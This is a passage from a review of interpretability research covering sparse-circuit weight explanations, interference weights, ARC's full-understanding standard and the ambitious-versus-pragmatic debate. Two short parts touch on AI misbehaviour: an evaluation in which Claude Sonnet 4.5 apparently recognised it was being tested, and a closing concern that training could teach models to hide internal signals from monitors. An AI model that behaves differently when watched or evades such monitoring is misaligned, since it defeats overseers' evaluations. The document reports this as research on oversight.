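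$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

If zeroing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75, which is just enough to pass. Restoring the weight only where the condition fails must recover no more than 0.25. The condition must also hold on at most half of all tokens, since otherwise an always-true condition would pass. A random condition that holds on 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the loss increase, so it would fail.

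The share of non-zero weights that pass depends heavily on how strictly one tests them:

| Model | Tested on the text used to write the condition | Tested on one new sample | Reliably passes across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

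The workshop abstract's figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, match the middle column. The models rank in the same order in every column, and this order did not change when the researchers used other language models to write the conditions. The percentages are much less certain, because changing the language model moved them by as much as 30 points.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. This is true but uninformative, because about 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero and so count as explained before anyone examines them. Explaining 15% of the rest raises the total to 99.15%. The zeros make the model simpler, but all of its behaviour comes from the other 1%.

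Some of the unexplained weights may have clear roles that the conditions can't express. Most conditions check a single token, and few extend beyond two or three neighbouring ones. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best condition that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the conditions could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The researchers therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

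The method can also reveal structure that isn't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs, others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. But it has 86 non-zero input weights, and only the 20 with the largest effects were described. The other 66 each had an effect too weak to measure on the text the researchers used, so we don't know what those weights do together.

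Even a perfect score would leave part of the question open, because the conditions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. If we know that a weight matters on "import" and "from", we still don't know what the model would predict there without it.

### Large weights that do no useful work

Explaining weights one at a time also assumes that each weight serves a function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) found that many connections in a trained model don't.

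These connections are virtual weights, which the model doesn't store but we can calculate by multiplying the weights it does store. One example is the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's unembedding vector, which researchers use to measure how strongly the neuron pushes the model toward or away from predicting that token. The Anthropic model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' unembedding vectors can't all be perpendicular. Many of these dot products will therefore be well above or below zero by accident.

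The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", it has to predict the final "E". The last input token is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read only the weights might mistake this one for a rule about how words end.

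The researchers measured two things about each virtual weight. Its *helpfulness* is how much the average loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ is the list of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit, and $p$ the model's probabilities, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

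where the variance is taken over tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and the average is over text. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another adds 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.00002 and the second of about 0.026, more than a thousand times as much, although the first weight is four times as large. The "utions" weight is large but ineffective for the same reason, because other parts of the model make that token very unlikely.

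Weights can also be misleading when their effects cancel out. One feature in the model fires on line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from the token's position in the text. These weights don't matter much because attention carries an almost exactly opposite signal about position, and the two add up to a nearly constant amount. The feature's trigger depends more on which tokens it suppresses.

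To measure how much would remain without such interference, the researchers wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, outputs and the features of a transcoder that replaced the MLP layer. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but that still left about 50 million weights for a model with one layer.

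A more selective filter would leave fewer weights. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness. That would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's original parameter count. Keeping 99% of the helpfulness would require 13.6% of the weights. These estimates ignore the effect of removing many weights at once.

The researchers suspect that their choice of units is the problem, since a model can be dense when described in one set of units and sparse in another. This is plausible, but nobody has found better units for this model. The result is still good evidence that removing interference alone does not make the weights readable.

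Sparse training gives a model fewer connections from the start, but sparse models are hard to keep interpretable past tens of millions of non-zero weights, well below GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters. Gao and colleagues also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think.

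### Full understanding of very small networks

Researchers disagree about what "fully interpretable" would mean. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a definition and a set of networks to test it on, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it had tried and failed to fully understand one with 432.

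ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights rather than measured on examples. Such an estimate passes one test if it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter test counts the remaining bits of surprise, including any surprising coincidences that the explanation itself relies on. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network during training.

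The simplest worked example is a network with ten parameters and two neurons. It must output the position of the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between its two logits always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to about one part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

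The total surprise was about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them accounted for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that training supplied. For a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one would no longer count as understanding.

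The 432-parameter network does the same task with ten numbers and 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates its neurons after each. Two of them work as a pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their approximate update rules are

$$n_2' = \max(0,\, n_2+n_4), \qquad n_4' = \max(0,\, x-n_2-n_4),$$

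where $x$ is the new number. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they give:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

ARC found similar formulas for three more neurons, which compute the maximum of all the numbers, or of all but one, minus the latest number. These formulas are more precise than almost any description of a neuron in a language model. They also led to a design for a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The small errors in the formulas also add up. ARC therefore couldn't deduce the trained network's accuracy and doesn't claim to understand that network.

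This standard is stricter than what most people mean by understanding, since someone might know how a network works without being able to derive the 95.3% figure. The standard is more useful for rare events, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates. If a network produces some output only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds about once in a million inputs, we would need roughly $10^{18}$ random inputs to estimate how often the output occurs. If we know this structure, we can estimate how often each condition holds separately, using about three million inputs in total. Such an explanation could detect rare behaviour that doesn't show up in average loss.

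ARC argues that networks with a few hundred parameters will need to be easy for researchers to understand before they can hope to understand language models with billions. GPT-2 Small has nearly 290,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network. However, difficulty may not grow steadily with size. When Gao and colleagues made a sparse model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret. A tiny dense network has to fit its whole task into a few neurons, so some larger networks might be easier to interpret. This is unconfirmed, because no one has fully understood a larger network by ARC's standard.

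### Whether full understanding is the right goal

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that attempts to reverse engineer AI systems will probably fail. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules or neurons. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model whose weights fill terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Such compression, they say, would suggest that the model didn't need to be so large. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

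Hendrycks and Hiscott draw their main evidence from the field's record, including the BERT illusion and a 2020 finding that some maps of the "important" parts of an image barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them to alter the model's behaviour.

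The record the essay describes is real, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. The BERT result shows that lists of top activations mislead, and later researchers responded by testing descriptions on all kinds of inputs. The essay also appeared six months before OpenAI's sparse circuits. Its argument about unusual cases is stronger, and several results since then support it. For example, the name circuit reproduces GPT-2's typical behaviour but few of its mistakes. An undated Stanford post, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing useful. It notes that the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for another kind of language model. This fairly answers the complaint by showing that partial understanding is useful, but it doesn't show that full understanding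 is possible.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants to judge partial understanding by its uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on related tasks that researchers can test today. He recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail.

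*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes two cases that influenced the team's change of approach. In the first, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, and the model seemed to behave perfectly, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about tests and on prompts about real users, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so they could evaluate it again without tracing a circuit. The second case was the team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. These were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, describing linear probes as boring but effective.

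These cases show that researchers can do useful things without a full explanation, which is what Nanda set out to show. They don't show that a full explanation is impossible or that simple methods will keep working. Subtracting a direction may also change things the researchers didn't measure.

Gao argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month as Nanda's post. The essay compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a little information at a time and can mislead, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing. Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works makes us more likely to know when it will stop working on future systems unlike today's.

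The essay's evidence is the progress from the name circuit's 26 attention heads to sparse circuits with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the new circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret. Gao is also frank about how much work remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, and neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao proposes an interpretable counterpart of GPT-1 as a goal and accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

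In a reply to the essay, one commenter argued that understanding a whole model is impossible because it contains more detail than any person can hold in their head. The commenter anticipated the comparison with large computer programs, which engineers handle by looking up the part they need, and argued that being sure of an answer about one part of a model requires knowing the whole, since hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer. Self-repair makes this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. ARC's approach avoids the limit on human memory, because an algorithm could work out the explanation and no person would have to read it. ARC accepts that this may no longer count as interpretability.

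Another commenter defended Gao's goal by pointing to a weakness in the pragmatic approach. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, the training may produce models that hide the signal instead of behaving well. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers fix the cause of bad behavior. No one has tested this, because it would require a much more complete explanation of a capable model than any that exists.
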